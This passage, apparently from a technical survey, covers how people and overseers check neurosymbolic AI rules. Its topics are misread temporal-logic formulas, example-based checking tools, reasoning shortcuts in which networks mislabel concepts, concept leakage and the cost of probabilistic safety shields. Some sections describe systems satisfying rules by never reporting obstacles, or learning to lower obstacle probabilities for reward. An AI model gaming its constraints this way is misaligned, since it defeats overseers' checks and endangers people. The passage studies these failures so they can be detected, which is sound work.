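| Task for the blue team | Reach a flag and return home | Reach a target |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Symbols in the rules | 17–49 | 43–97 |
| People who gave up | Not excluded | Excluded |
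| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |

The number of answers matters most, because random guessing gives 33% with three options and 50% with two. A rough correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess at random. If $a$ is their accuracy and $g$ is the accuracy of guessing, the share of cases in which they know the answer is

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}$$

This gives about 18% for the first experiment and 30% for the second, or 24% for the people in the second who only read the rules, as everyone did in the first. Most of the apparent improvement therefore disappears, and excluding people who gave up could account for some of the rest. The correction is crude because participants in the first experiment did not guess evenly, but it is a good reason not to treat 65% as evidence of progress. The second experiment did not find the bias towards approval, as people's accuracy did not differ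 significantly between valid and invalid rule sets.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Training reduces some of these difficulties but doesn't remove them. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students of applied logic and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a related language without numerical time limits. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. They were fairly good at translating formulas into English but made many mistakes when writing formulas.

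One common mistake is to leave out $G$, or "always", because it seems implied. For example, the requirement "whenever there is an obstacle, the car eventually brakes" should be written as $G(\text{obstacle} \rightarrow F\,\text{brake})$. Without the $G$, the formula applies only to the first moment of the drive. If the road is clear when the car sets off, the car can ignore every later obstacle without breaking the rule.

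Some people also misread the word "until". In this logic, "the car waits until the light is green" means the light must eventually turn green, which some people don't realise. The rule also lets the car keep waiting after the light changes, though some people assume it doesn't. An overseer who makes this second mistake might approve the rule for a car that then sits at a green light.

People can also write a correct formula while misunderstanding one of its operators. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone who writes "x until y, and eventually y" has added an unnecessary condition, probably because they think "until" allows y never to happen. That person may then misread other formulas that use "until".

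People make similar mistakes in other formal languages. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with Z, a language for specifying software, in which trained computer scientists applied habits from everyday language. They did this particularly when the formulas referred to real-world things, because they reasoned about the things instead of the formulas. Names such as `obstacle` make a rule easier to read, but they may also lead readers to assume conditions that the rule doesn't contain.

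### Judging examples instead of formulas

If people have trouble imagining the cases a rule allows, software can show them some. Prasad, Austen and colleagues take this approach with PICK, a tool they present in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. The user describes a rule in English, and a language model proposes several formal versions. PICK then finds examples that some versions allow and others forbid, and the user accepts or rejects each one. By default, PICK discards a version after two answers contradict it, and selects the last version left if the user's answers have also supported it.

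For the obstacle rule, PICK could show users a drive in which the road is clear at first, an obstacle appears later and the car never brakes. The version without $G$ accepts this drive, while the correct version rejects it. A user's rejection of the drive therefore counts against the faulty formula, even if the user doesn't know what $G$ means.

The researchers tested PICK on text patterns, such as valid times of day, and on access-control rules, which state who may view or change a document. Each group had 50 people. The table gives the percentage who reached the right answer:

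| Task | Chose from a list of formulas | Judged examples, formulas visible | Judged examples, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a and b | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Dates | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Student grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
| Computer systems | 46 | 60 | 64 |

People who judged examples did better on every task, and the improvement was statistically significant for at least one version of PICK on five of the seven tasks. Also seeing the formulas made no significant difference. Thirteen of the people who chose from a list of text patterns said they used such patterns regularly, but none of them got both the first task and the dates task right.

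None of the candidate formulas in the dates task was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. About two thirds of PICK's users did so, compared with a quarter of those who only saw the list. On the access-control tasks, PICK's users were also more likely to reject every candidate when one was correct. Rejecting a correct rule takes extra time, but it is safer than choosing a subtly wrong one, because the user knows that something needs fixing.

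Prasad and colleagues compared 50 people who did not need to know temporal logic with trained participants from two earlier studies, including that of Greenman and colleagues. The newcomers judged sequences of coloured lights to help select among formulas that the trained participants had written. Over three problems, the newcomers reached the correct formula 56.0% of the time, while the trained participants had written a correct one 43.3% and 44.0% of the time in the two studies. The newcomers' task was easier because a correct formula was always among the candidates, and they did clearly better on only one problem, which required a red light to be on exactly once. The comparison still suggests that people can help choose a formula they couldn't have written.

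PICK checks whether a rule matches what the user meant, not whether obeying it leads to a good outcome. Similar software could help check outcomes by searching for a plan that obeys every rule and still loses the game. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people such cases automatically. In their game, a computer could have done the whole check, because "winning" had an exact definition. But they used winning to stand in for aims that are harder to define, such as looking out for cyclists, where a person still has to judge whether the example is acceptable.

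### Rules with probabilities

None of these experiments measured whether people could predict what a ProbLog program or a Markov logic network would do. The closest was the Pong questionnaire, which included NUDGE's weighted rules. One rule gave weight 0.38 to moving up when the ball is above the paddle and travelling right. To predict the agent's move, a reader would have to work out how strongly each rule applies, multiply that by its weight, combine the rules for each action and compare the totals. Participants only rated the rules. In the cooking game of Paleja and colleagues, people could change the probabilities in their teammate's decision tree, but the researchers measured the resulting scores, not whether people could predict a change's effect.

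A good test would ask people to predict the effect of editing a rule. For example, in the driving shield of Yang and colleagues, lowering the chance that accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the shielded car's probability of accelerating from 0.27 to 0.44. Someone who understood the rules but not how the shield reweights actions might expect no change, because the rules still describe the same danger.

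Judging single examples would not help much with this kind of rule. Both versions of the shield sometimes let the car accelerate towards an obstacle and sometimes make it brake, so a person could not tell them apart from a single drive. They would have to compare rates over dozens of drives, or software would have to report the rates. Absolute prohibitions are easier to check with examples, because one drive in which the car does the forbidden thing shows that the rule has failed.

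## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

Someone can read a rule correctly and still misunderstand the agent if the rule's symbols are poorly grounded. Engineers often train the network that produces these symbols only on final answers, such as whether the car should have stopped. The network can then give the right answers while its symbols stand for the wrong things. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

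### A car that swaps two symbols

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Suppose the car's network has swapped the two symbols:

| On the road | Correct network reports | Swapped network reports | Action in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
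| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The swapped network always stops when it should, and its training loss is the same as the correct network's. If $r$ is the probability it gives to a red light and $p$ the probability it gives to a pedestrian, and the two are independent, then

$$P(\text{stop}) = 1 - (1-r)(1-p)$$

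For an image of a red light, a correct network might output $r = 0.9$ and $p = 0.2$, which makes the probability of stopping 0.92. The swapped network outputs $r = 0.2$ and $p = 0.9$, which gives the same probability and therefore the same loss, $-\log 0.92 \approx 0.08$. Exchanging $r$ and $p$ never changes the formula, so more images labelled "stop" or "go" can't distinguish the two networks. Which one training produces depends on chance factors, such as the random starting weights.

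The fault appears when someone reuses the network in an ambulance and adds a rule that lets the ambulance pass red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. With a pedestrian ahead and no traffic light, the swapped network outputs 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". The ambulance then drives on with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 for the correct network. Adding a reasonable rule has made the vehicle dangerous, even though nobody has changed the network.

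Formal verification would not catch this error. Software could correctly prove that the ambulance never drives on when `pedestrian` is true, but the proof would cover only the symbol, not actual pedestrians. The log offers a better chance of catching the error, because it would record a red light as the reason for stopping at a pedestrian, but an overseer would have to compare the log with the camera image to notice.

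### Counting the possible shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts (the things that symbols name) that fits the training data as well as possible but doesn't match the true concepts. They also show how to count the shortcuts in a task. Let $g$ be the true concepts in a training example, $\alpha$ a mapping from true concepts to reported ones, and $\beta$ the rules that turn concepts into an answer. The number of mappings that fit the data is

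$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big\}$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the mapping gives the right answer on every example, and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{A}$ contains every mapping the network can learn. One of the mappings that fit is the correct one, and the rest are shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image determines the true concepts and that these concepts determine the answer.

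The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two training images: a 4 beside a 5, labelled 9, and a 3 beside a 2, labelled 5. The network reads each digit separately. It can read the 4 and the 5 as any two digits that add up to 9, which allows 10 possibilities, and the 3 and the 2 as any two that add up to 5, which allows 6. So 60 readings fit the data, and the 59 incorrect ones are shortcuts. In one, the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

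Four conditions determine the count:

- **The rules.** Shortcuts need rules that allow the same answer to follow from different concepts. "Red light or pedestrian" does this, whereas a task that asks for $2a + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, has a different answer for every combination and so has no shortcuts.
- **The training data.** Adding the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the small example removes all 59 shortcuts. The first sum fixes the reading of 5, and the other digits follow.
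- **The training objective.** A loss that depends only on the answer accepts every reading that produces it. Extra terms in the loss can rule some of them out.
- **The network's architecture.** If a network reports whether two bits differ, and sees both bits at once, there are 15 shortcuts even when the training data include every combination. If it reads each bit separately with the same weights, the only shortcut is to call every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0.

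A network that sees both digits in an addition at once does not have to learn to recognize each one. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that it could report 8 and 2 for every pair that adds up to 10.

### Satisfying a rule by never using it

The rule "if P then Q" holds whenever P is false, so a network that never reports P never breaks it. A car trained on "if there is an obstacle, do not accelerate" could comply by reporting that every road is clear. In the semantic loss example, lowering the reported probability of an obstacle already reduced the penalty more than braking did.

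Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested how often this happens. They removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and supplied a rule instead: if an image turned upside down looks like a 9, the original is a 6. The table gives percentages for some of the systems they compared:

| System | All digits read correctly | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 | 6s read as 6 |
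|---|---|---|---|
| Network without the rule | 88.4 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 76.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 96.7 | 77.7 | 92.3 |

The network trained with semantic loss never broke the rule on these images, but it also never recognised a 6. An overseer who counted only violations would have ranked it first. DeepStochLog, a grammar-based relative of DeepProbLog, learned to recognise the digit almost perfectly.

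Takemura and Inoue's own method writes the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one symbol or its negation, so when a rule is broken, the correction goes directly to the network outputs responsible. The method was less successful on a second collection of handwritten digits, where it recognised 42.4% of the 6s. It also did less well on the original collection when the researchers hid the 9s instead, recognising 65.6% of them.

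### Right answers, wrong concepts

Shortcuts are common in experiments, including some with complete training data. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on every possible pair of digits, and kept 30 runs of each method that fitted the sums almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of these runs learned a shortcut when the network processed both digits together, but none did when it processed each digit separately.

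A model that reads digits separately can still misidentify them if the training data leave out too many pairs. Another test trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even digits or two odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 out of 100 on the sums and 0.1 on the digits. With semantic loss, the scores were 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

The next table includes real driving scenes. The first two rows come from Song and Hoehndorf (2026), *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, and the third from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues. The "Answers" and "Concepts" columns give results for DeepProbLog, or a close variant, trained on answers alone. The last column shows how well a network identified the concepts when trained with concept labels. All scores are out of 100.

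| Task | Answers | Concepts | Concepts, with concept labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4, four pairs in training | 100 | 28 | 70 |
| Driving, 6 concepts | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| Driving, 21 concepts | 71 | 39 | 61 |

The driving scores remain low even with concept labels, so shortcuts can't be the only problem. Some concepts are hard to see, and Marconato, Vergari and colleagues found that the annotations needed for left turns were often wrong. But concept labels raised the third row's score by 21 points, and someone looking only at the answers would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

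A shortcut that is possible may never occur. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic and found 94 shortcuts, all in multiplications by zero. If one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so the answer can't correct a misreading of the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved like zero, all the shortcuts involved 7 instead. The analysis had also found ambiguities in twelve other places, but no shortcuts occurred there. An overseer can use the count of possible shortcuts to decide where to look, but not to estimate how often a network goes wrong.

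### What the remedies cost

The two-sum example gives a rough idea of how much each remedy can achieve. These counts assume that training works perfectly:

| Change to training | Readings left, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Different digits must get different names | 36 |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Label the 4s | 6 |
| Also predict the product | 4 |
| Label the 4s and the 3s | 1 |

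**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy, but they take a lot of work to produce. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong. In the driving test with 21 concepts, the labels also lowered DeepProbLog's score on the answers from 71.4 to 68.2. Another method compares each new image with a few labelled examples of each concept. According to the overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, this removed all shortcuts in three families of benchmarks, but for driving, neither this method nor full labelling removed them all.

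**Training on several tasks at once** leaves fewer readings that fit them all. In an experiment with a few pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it learned only sums and 38 when it learned only products, but 99.8 when it learned both. The tasks have to complement each other. According to the overview, sums and products together leave only the correct reading in the two-sum example, but swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sums nor the products, so the table shows four readings. Adding the task of identifying the larger digit would remove the three remaining shortcuts.

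**Reconstruction** requires a second network to redraw the image from the reported concepts. It needs no labels, and it discourages a network from giving two different digits the same name. It can't prevent a clean swap of two digits' names, because the second network can learn to draw a 4 when it receives a 5. On the even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. Combining it with labels for some concepts and a penalty for using some digits too rarely raised the score to 96.2. The same combination reached only 47.2 with semantic loss, so a remedy that works in one system may not work in another.

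**Extra rules** can also separate concepts that the original rules treat alike. Song and Hoehndorf add these rules as preferences instead of absolute limits, so that one mistaken rule can't exclude the correct reading. On sums, this raised the concept score from about 21 to 50, mainly because one rule described the order of the digits. On driving, the score rose only from 31 to 36. When they deliberately added a rule that favoured a shortcut, the system followed it.

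### Checking the rules before training

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to search for readings that satisfy the rules but differ from the intended one. In one example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two do as well. If each digit must also appear once, eight readings fit. Labelling the image of 0 leaves two readings, and labelling the image of 1 as well leaves only the correct one.

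Takemura and colleagues show that checking only whether any two symbols can be swapped without breaking a rule can miss shortcuts. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each digit to be one more than the previous digit, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but reading 0 as 1, 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 breaks none.

The researchers also wrote a repair program that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one symbol that the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. It needed only one or two corrections on each of four tasks involving digits, but 21 on a driving task with 21 symbols. A person would then have checked every symbol, so the rules would have saved no work. The program reportedly failed on a second driving task with 21 symbols, which is puzzling because fixing the meanings of all 21 would leave only one reading.

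The driving results are also rough because they come from a handful of made-up scenes instead of the full data, so they may overstate the number of shortcuts. Xu adds that the paper's definition of symmetry assumes all concepts share one set of values, but in four of its benchmarks they don't. If one of those benchmarks were forced to fit the definition, symmetry would fail to explain 91% of the pairs of alternative readings. With a definition that suits the benchmark, symmetry would explain all of them.

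Takemura and Inoue measured how much adding sums to the training set helps. With four training sums of digits from 0 to 4, their method read 41.1% of digits correctly. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 raised this to 68.3%, and also adding 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 raised it to 99.5%. They report that DeepStochLog never exceeded 1% and conclude that it could not escape its shortcuts, but its scores look like fractions that were not converted to percentages. Guessing among five digits would score about 20%. DeepStochLog's scores in the five versions of the test were 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which are close to those of another system, NeurASP, if multiplied by 100 (NeurASP scored 41.0, 41.1, 91.5, 99.4 and 99.5). If so, DeepStochLog's accuracy also rose with the extra sums.

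### Networks that express doubt

If the data don't determine what a symbol means, a system could at least report that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading belief evenly over the concepts that fit the data equally well.

A single network with independent outputs can't split probability evenly between the stop rule's two symbols and still make stopping certain. If it gives each symbol 0.5 when a pedestrian is present, the formula makes the probability of stopping only 0.75, and training penalises the network because the correct answer is certain. The network gets a lower loss by giving one symbol a high probability, even without evidence for that choice.

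An ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task, avoids this difficulty. One network can assign all its probability to a pedestrian and another to a red light. Both output "stop", but their average gives each symbol a probability of 0.5. An ambulance using this average would have a reason to slow down, since there may be a pedestrian. The BEARS method trains the networks to predict different concepts wherever those concepts still lead to the correct answers.

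Song and Hoehndorf, who propose a competing method, tested BEARS with three networks on the six driving concepts. The ensemble had three times as many weights as a single network. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.33 to 0.18, but its concept score was slightly lower, at 29 compared with 33. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have found the same shortcut.

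### When a number carries more than its name

A symbol can be correct and still mislead a reader. In a concept bottleneck model, a network gives each named concept a score, and a second learned layer computes the answer from the scores. Suppose the network scores "pedestrian" at 0.95 for a person stepping into the road and 0.6 for a person waiting on the pavement, and the second layer brakes only above 0.8. Both scores correctly count as "yes", so they pass a test of concept accuracy. But the score also carries information about movement, which a reader can't tell from its name. This problem is known as concept leakage.

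An overseer who reads "pedestrian: yes" in both cases can't explain why the car braked in only one of them. And if the overseer corrected the 0.6 to 1 because there is clearly a pedestrian, the car would brake for a person who is standing still.

Fixed logical rules allow less leakage than a learned second layer, but they don't prevent it if actions depend on the exact probability. In Yang and colleagues' driving shield, for example, the car accelerates more often when the perception network outputs a lower probability of an obstacle in front. If the network were trained on reward, it might learn to output lower probabilities wherever driving fast earns more reward. Yang and colleagues avoided this by training their perception networks beforehand.

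A simple test for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the rules use it. If the answers get much worse, the scores contained more than a yes or no. The extra information might be legitimate uncertainty, so an overseer would then need to check whether scores of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. Rounding permanently would stop most leakage, but it would also discard the uncertainty that probabilistic logic is meant to use.

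### What to check before trusting a symbol

Whether a symbol means what its name says depends first on how the network learned it. Training a detector separately on images labelled "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian" discourages it from swapping pedestrians with red lights, because a swap would raise its loss. This protection lasts only if engineers then freeze the detector's weights. If they keep training it with only "stop" and "go" labels, the two symbols become interchangeable again.

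Marconato, Vergari and colleagues compared a frozen detector with a network trained jointly on concept labels and driving actions, using the driving task with 21 concepts. Their concept scores were nearly the same, 60.3 for the frozen detector and 60.5 for the joint network, but the frozen detector scored lower on actions, 64.8 against 68.2. Leakage might explain why joint training improved action prediction but not concept prediction. Training on the actions may also have made up for poor concept labels. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

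A detector trained separately from the rules can still make ordinary mistakes. If most pedestrians in its training images are on crossings, it may learn to detect crossings instead. The language model that judges predicates in PL-Guard was also trained separately, and it still gave a low score to a request for another person's record. Even a good detector cannot make up for a predicate that nobody has defined.

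The most informative test images show one concept without another that usually accompanies it, such as a pedestrian with no red light. The first few such images would reveal a complete swap. Rarer errors take more images to find, since 100 correct results in a row are still consistent with an error rate of about 3%. An overseer should compare every true concept with every reported one, because a summary that only detects merged concepts will miss a complete swap. If nobody has labelled any concepts, engineers can train several networks from different starting weights and examine the images on which their symbols disagree.

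These checks need repeating when the rules change, even if the network stays the same. Under the original stop rule, swapping red lights and pedestrians affected only the car's explanations. The emergency rule treated the two differently, which made the swap dangerous. Before approving a rule change, an overseer can list the symbols that the old rules treated alike and the new rules treat differently, and test those first.

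## How far does probabilistic reasoning scale?

A shield must compute how safe each action is before the agent acts, and a driving agent may need the answer many times a second. This is quick with a handful of sensors and rules, but the amount of computation can grow exponentially as the rules cover more objects or look further ahead. Most ways to reduce it give up either the exact probability or part of the explanation that an overseer could read.

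### Why exact probabilities are hard to compute

ProbLog, semantic loss and semantic probabilistic layers all add up the probabilities of the worlds in which a formula is true. This is called weighted model counting, because logicians call such worlds models of the formula.

If there are $n$ independent facts, each with probability 0.5, all $2^n$ worlds are equally likely, so multiplying a formula's probability by $2^n$ gives the number of worlds in which it is true. Any method that computes probabilities can therefore count a formula's solutions. Computer scientists call the class of such counting problems #P (pronounced "sharp P"). Weighted model counting is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Even deciding whether a formula has any solution is famously hard, and every known method for counting all the solutions takes exponential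 time in the worst case.

Rules that are easy to read can still be hard to compile into an exact circuit. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), the rules of an ordinary 9×9 Sudoku consist of 810 constraints, each requiring two particular cells to differ. There are $9^{81}$ ways to fill the grid, of which about $6.67 \times 10^{21}$ are valid, and no existing software can compile the rules into an exact circuit of manageable size in reasonable time.

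### Building the circuit once

Knowledge compilation moves most of the work to before the agent starts. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) illustrates this with the formula "there is a burglary or an earthquake". One network estimates the probability $b$ of a burglary from video, and another estimates the probability $e$ of an earthquake from a seismic sensor. To avoid counting the world with both events twice, the compiler rewrites the formula as "there is a burglary, or there is an earthquake and no burglary", which gives the circuit

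$$P = b + (1-b)\,e$$

If $b$ is 0.1 and $e$ is 0.2, the result is 0.28. When a new video frame arrives, $b$ changes but the circuit doesn't, so the system repeats only one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition.

For large formulas, finding such a rewriting is the hard part. Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024) point out in *KLay* that training evaluates the same circuit many times, so a slow compilation can be worthwhile. An overseer can't read the finished circuit, but this is less of a problem because the circuit computes exactly what the rules define. The overseer can change a probability and keep the circuit, but changing a rule usually means compiling again, and a one-line edit could make the new circuit much larger.

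### From one step ahead to four

Yang and colleagues measured this growth by making their shield look further ahead in Pacman. To look $N$ steps ahead, the agent needs a sensor for every cell within $N$ moves, which comes to $2N(N+1)$ sensors.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| Circuit size | 116 | 1,073 | 8,246 | 373,676 |
| Compilation (seconds) | 0.29 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 15.94 |
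| Evaluation (seconds) | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 27.39 |
| Violations (0 to 1) | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.57 | – |
| Reward (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | – |

Looking ahead made the agent safer and slightly more successful, with most of the benefit coming from the second step. Adding a fourth lookahead step made the circuit 45 times larger. Compiling it still took only 16 seconds, so the bottleneck was evaluation, which must be repeated. If each of the 600,000 training steps had needed one evaluation, run one at a time, training would have taken about 190 days. That probably explains why there are no results for looking four steps ahead.

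The program itself hardly grows, because its crash rule works for any number of steps. The rule says that the agent crashes if it is in the same cell as a fire ghost at the same time. The two-step program simplifies by treating every cell that a ghost could move into as occupied, so it overestimates the danger. An overseer could notice this in a few lines of ProbLog, but would have little chance of finding it in the circuit.

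### Learning long-run safety

Probabilistic Option Shielding, which researchers published in November 2026, keeps the logic to one step and learns the rest from experience. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, the agent chooses among options, which are stretches of behaviour such as "drive right to the next junction". An option is safe if every step in it is safe. Its safety $S$, starting from state $s$, obeys a recursion:

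$$S(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}|s,a)\,\big(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,S(s',o)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a$ is the first action the option takes, $s'$ is the state it leads to, and $\beta(s')$ is the probability that the option ends there. If the option ends, its safety is that of the step just taken. If it continues, the formula multiplies that step's safety by the safety of the remaining steps. An option with two steps that are 0.9 and 0.8 safe is therefore 0.72 safe.

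Calculating the average in this formula would require a model of how the environment behaves, so the researchers instead train a critic, a network that estimates $S$. If the ProbLog rules assign the latest step a safety of 0.9 and the critic estimates 0.7 for the rest of the option, training moves the critic's estimate for the whole option towards 0.63. The agent reweights its options by these estimates, using the formula that an ordinary probabilistic shield applies to actions. The researchers prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the critic finds it.

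The method was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. On the larger map, pedestrians block the shortest route at school time and a military zone is always off limits, so the safe route is a long detour. With a critic that learned during training, the agent committed 87% fewer violations than an agent that chose among the same options without any safety mechanism, and 83% fewer than one trained with an adjustable penalty for violations. Those were the only two comparison agents that reliably reached the goal. An agent with the ordinary one-step shield committed few violations on this map but never learned the route.

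The comparison with the one-step shield is fairer on a smaller map, where both agents learned to reach the goal. On this map, the agent repeats its previous move 30% of the time whatever it chooses, so it has to avoid danger early. Option shielding reduced violations by 75% relative to the one-step shield, or by 98% if the critic had trained beforehand. It also took little compute. On a laptop, 100,000 steps took 193 seconds while also training the critic, compared with 126 seconds for the one-step shield. On the larger map, option shielding was faster.

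The researchers assumed that the rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. Under these conditions, the ProbLog program rates the safety of every step as either 0 or 1, so the experiments don't show how the method copes with uncertain perception. With uncertain perception, multiplying the safety of each step could give the wrong result. Suppose a faded sign gives a 10% chance that a whole street is off limits. Ten steps along the street would get a combined safety of 0.35, but the correct figure is 0.9 because the steps are either all allowed or all forbidden.

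The method also moves long-run judgement from the readable rules to a neural network. An overseer can read that a step is unsafe if the next cell contains a pedestrian, but can't read why the critic rates "go right" as dangerous from three streets away. The overseer can plot the critic's estimates on the map, as the researchers did, and compare them with what happens when the agent goes there. Editing is harder because the critic's only inputs are the agent's coordinates and whether it is school time. If an overseer moved the military zone, the one-step rules would apply to the new location immediately, but the agent would keep choosing options by the old estimates until the critic had learned new ones.

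### Faster circuits

Better software can speed up the calculation without changing its result. A circuit is an irregular network of small sums and products, which graphics processors (GPUs) handle poorly. KLay, by Maene and colleagues, sorts the circuit into layers so that a GPU can compute each layer's sums or products at once. One test used a circuit of 1.1 million nodes for finding routes on maps from the game Warcraft. Processing a batch of 128 examples, including the derivatives for training, took 11.5 seconds with the usual method and 1.6 milliseconds with KLay on a GPU.

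DeepLog, which Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLog*, present as a general engine for neurosymbolic systems, uses KLay to run its circuits. Its users can write rules in several logical languages and add them to ordinary PyTorch code. The table gives the time to add two handwritten numbers, in milliseconds per query and not counting compilation:

| Digits in each number | DeepProbLog | DeepLog, ordinary processor | DeepLog, GPU |
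|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.14 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 0.041 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 132 | 2.43 | 0.15 |
| 4 | – | 196 | 54 |

At three digits, DeepLog on a GPU is almost 900 times faster than DeepProbLog. But adding a fourth digit makes DeepLog 355 times slower, which cancels most of that speedup.

Rewriting the rules helped much more. The original program considers all combinations of digits at once. With rules that instead add column by column and carry, as people do, DeepLog added ten-digit numbers in 6.1 milliseconds per batch, compared with 5.2 for single digits. It got 85% of the ten-digit sums right. The errors came from misread digits, which are more likely when each sum has twenty digits to read. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* cautions that such a shortcut doesn't exist for every problem. Where one does, an overseer loses nothing, because the calculation is still exact and the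 carrying rule is about as easy to follow as the original.

### Approximate answers

*Scallop* (2023) describes a language that saves time by keeping only the $k$ most probable proofs of each conclusion. This gives an overseer a short list of genuine reasons, but the omitted proofs can matter. Suppose a car could crash in 20 independent ways, each with probability 0.05. The chance of a crash is 0.64, but a system that keeps three proofs would put it at 0.14. A shield that used this figure would greatly underestimate the danger, and nothing in the three proofs would reveal the mistake. To make this kind of reasoning fast on GPUs, *Lobster* (2025) keeps only the most probable proof, which would put the risk at 0.05. Its developers found one proof sufficient for most practical applications. That may be true for finding the best explanation, but a single proof is poorly suited to adding up many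 small risks.

Another common approximation treats the rules as independent and multiplies their probabilities. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* warns that the result can be arbitrarily wrong when rules share symbols. For example, if a network's outputs satisfy a rule with probability 0.6 and the rule is entered ten times, the exact probability of satisfying all ten copies is still 0.6, but multiplying gives about 0.006. An overseer who removed the duplicates could therefore change the agent's behaviour without changing what the rules require.

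The same paper proposes a more accurate method, which compresses the circuits as it combines them and so keeps track of the symbols they share. Across six tasks, its estimates were orders of magnitude closer to the exact values than those of earlier approximations. The compressed circuit no longer consists of "and" and "or" steps and can contain negative numbers, so an overseer can't extract a proof from it. However, some versions of the compression have a mathematical limit on their error.

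Neural networks can also replace the calculation entirely. *A-NeSI* (2022) trains one network to predict the result of weighted model counting and another to predict which symbols best explain an answer. Its developer reports in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) that the method handles far larger problems than exact inference without losing accuracy. The second network can explain simple decisions, but its explanations are predictions, so an overseer would have to test them against exact inference on smaller problems. An extension of the method guarantees that its answers are at least consistent with the rules.

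*DPNL* (2026) describes a system that lets users choose between an exact answer, an answer within a chosen error, and the best answer available when time runs out. On sums of numbers with up to eight digits, the time-limited option came within one percentage point of the accuracy of exact inference and cut the time spent on logic by a factor of 5 to 23. For a shield, the option with a chosen error is the most useful, because designers can add that error to the estimated risk so that the approximation doesn't understate the risk.

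Approximation also makes training harder, because training normally needs derivatives of the logical calculation. *EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) avoids the need for these derivatives. It first estimates which symbols would explain the correct answer, which can be done with any inference method, and then trains the network to predict those symbols.

### Keeping the rules and dropping the probabilities

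For an absolute prohibition, an overseer may care less about exact probabilities than about whether the output obeys the rule. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) guarantees compliance on problems where exact methods fail. Before the system runs, CASPER works out which values each output can take given the outputs before it. The system then goes through the outputs in order. If a network gives three colours probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 but the rules allow only the first, CASPER changes them to about 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2, which is just enough to make the permitted colour the most probable.

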